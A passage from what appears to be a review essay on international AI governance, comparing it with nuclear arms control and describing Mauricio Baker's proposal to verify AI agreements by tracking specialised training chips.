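Finally, states compete over AI but not over asteroids or dikes. In 1946, the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could badly hurt the other. If that is the right precedent, the United States and China may not agree on limits for AI until both feel threatened by it.

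Some cooperation could start sooner. In another study in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker argues that countries could check compliance with an AI agreement about as well as they have with nuclear ones if they focused on the specialised chips needed to train AI models. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does little once a trained model has leaked. Governments could test the idea on a small scale by inviting each other's inspectors to count the chips in one data centre.
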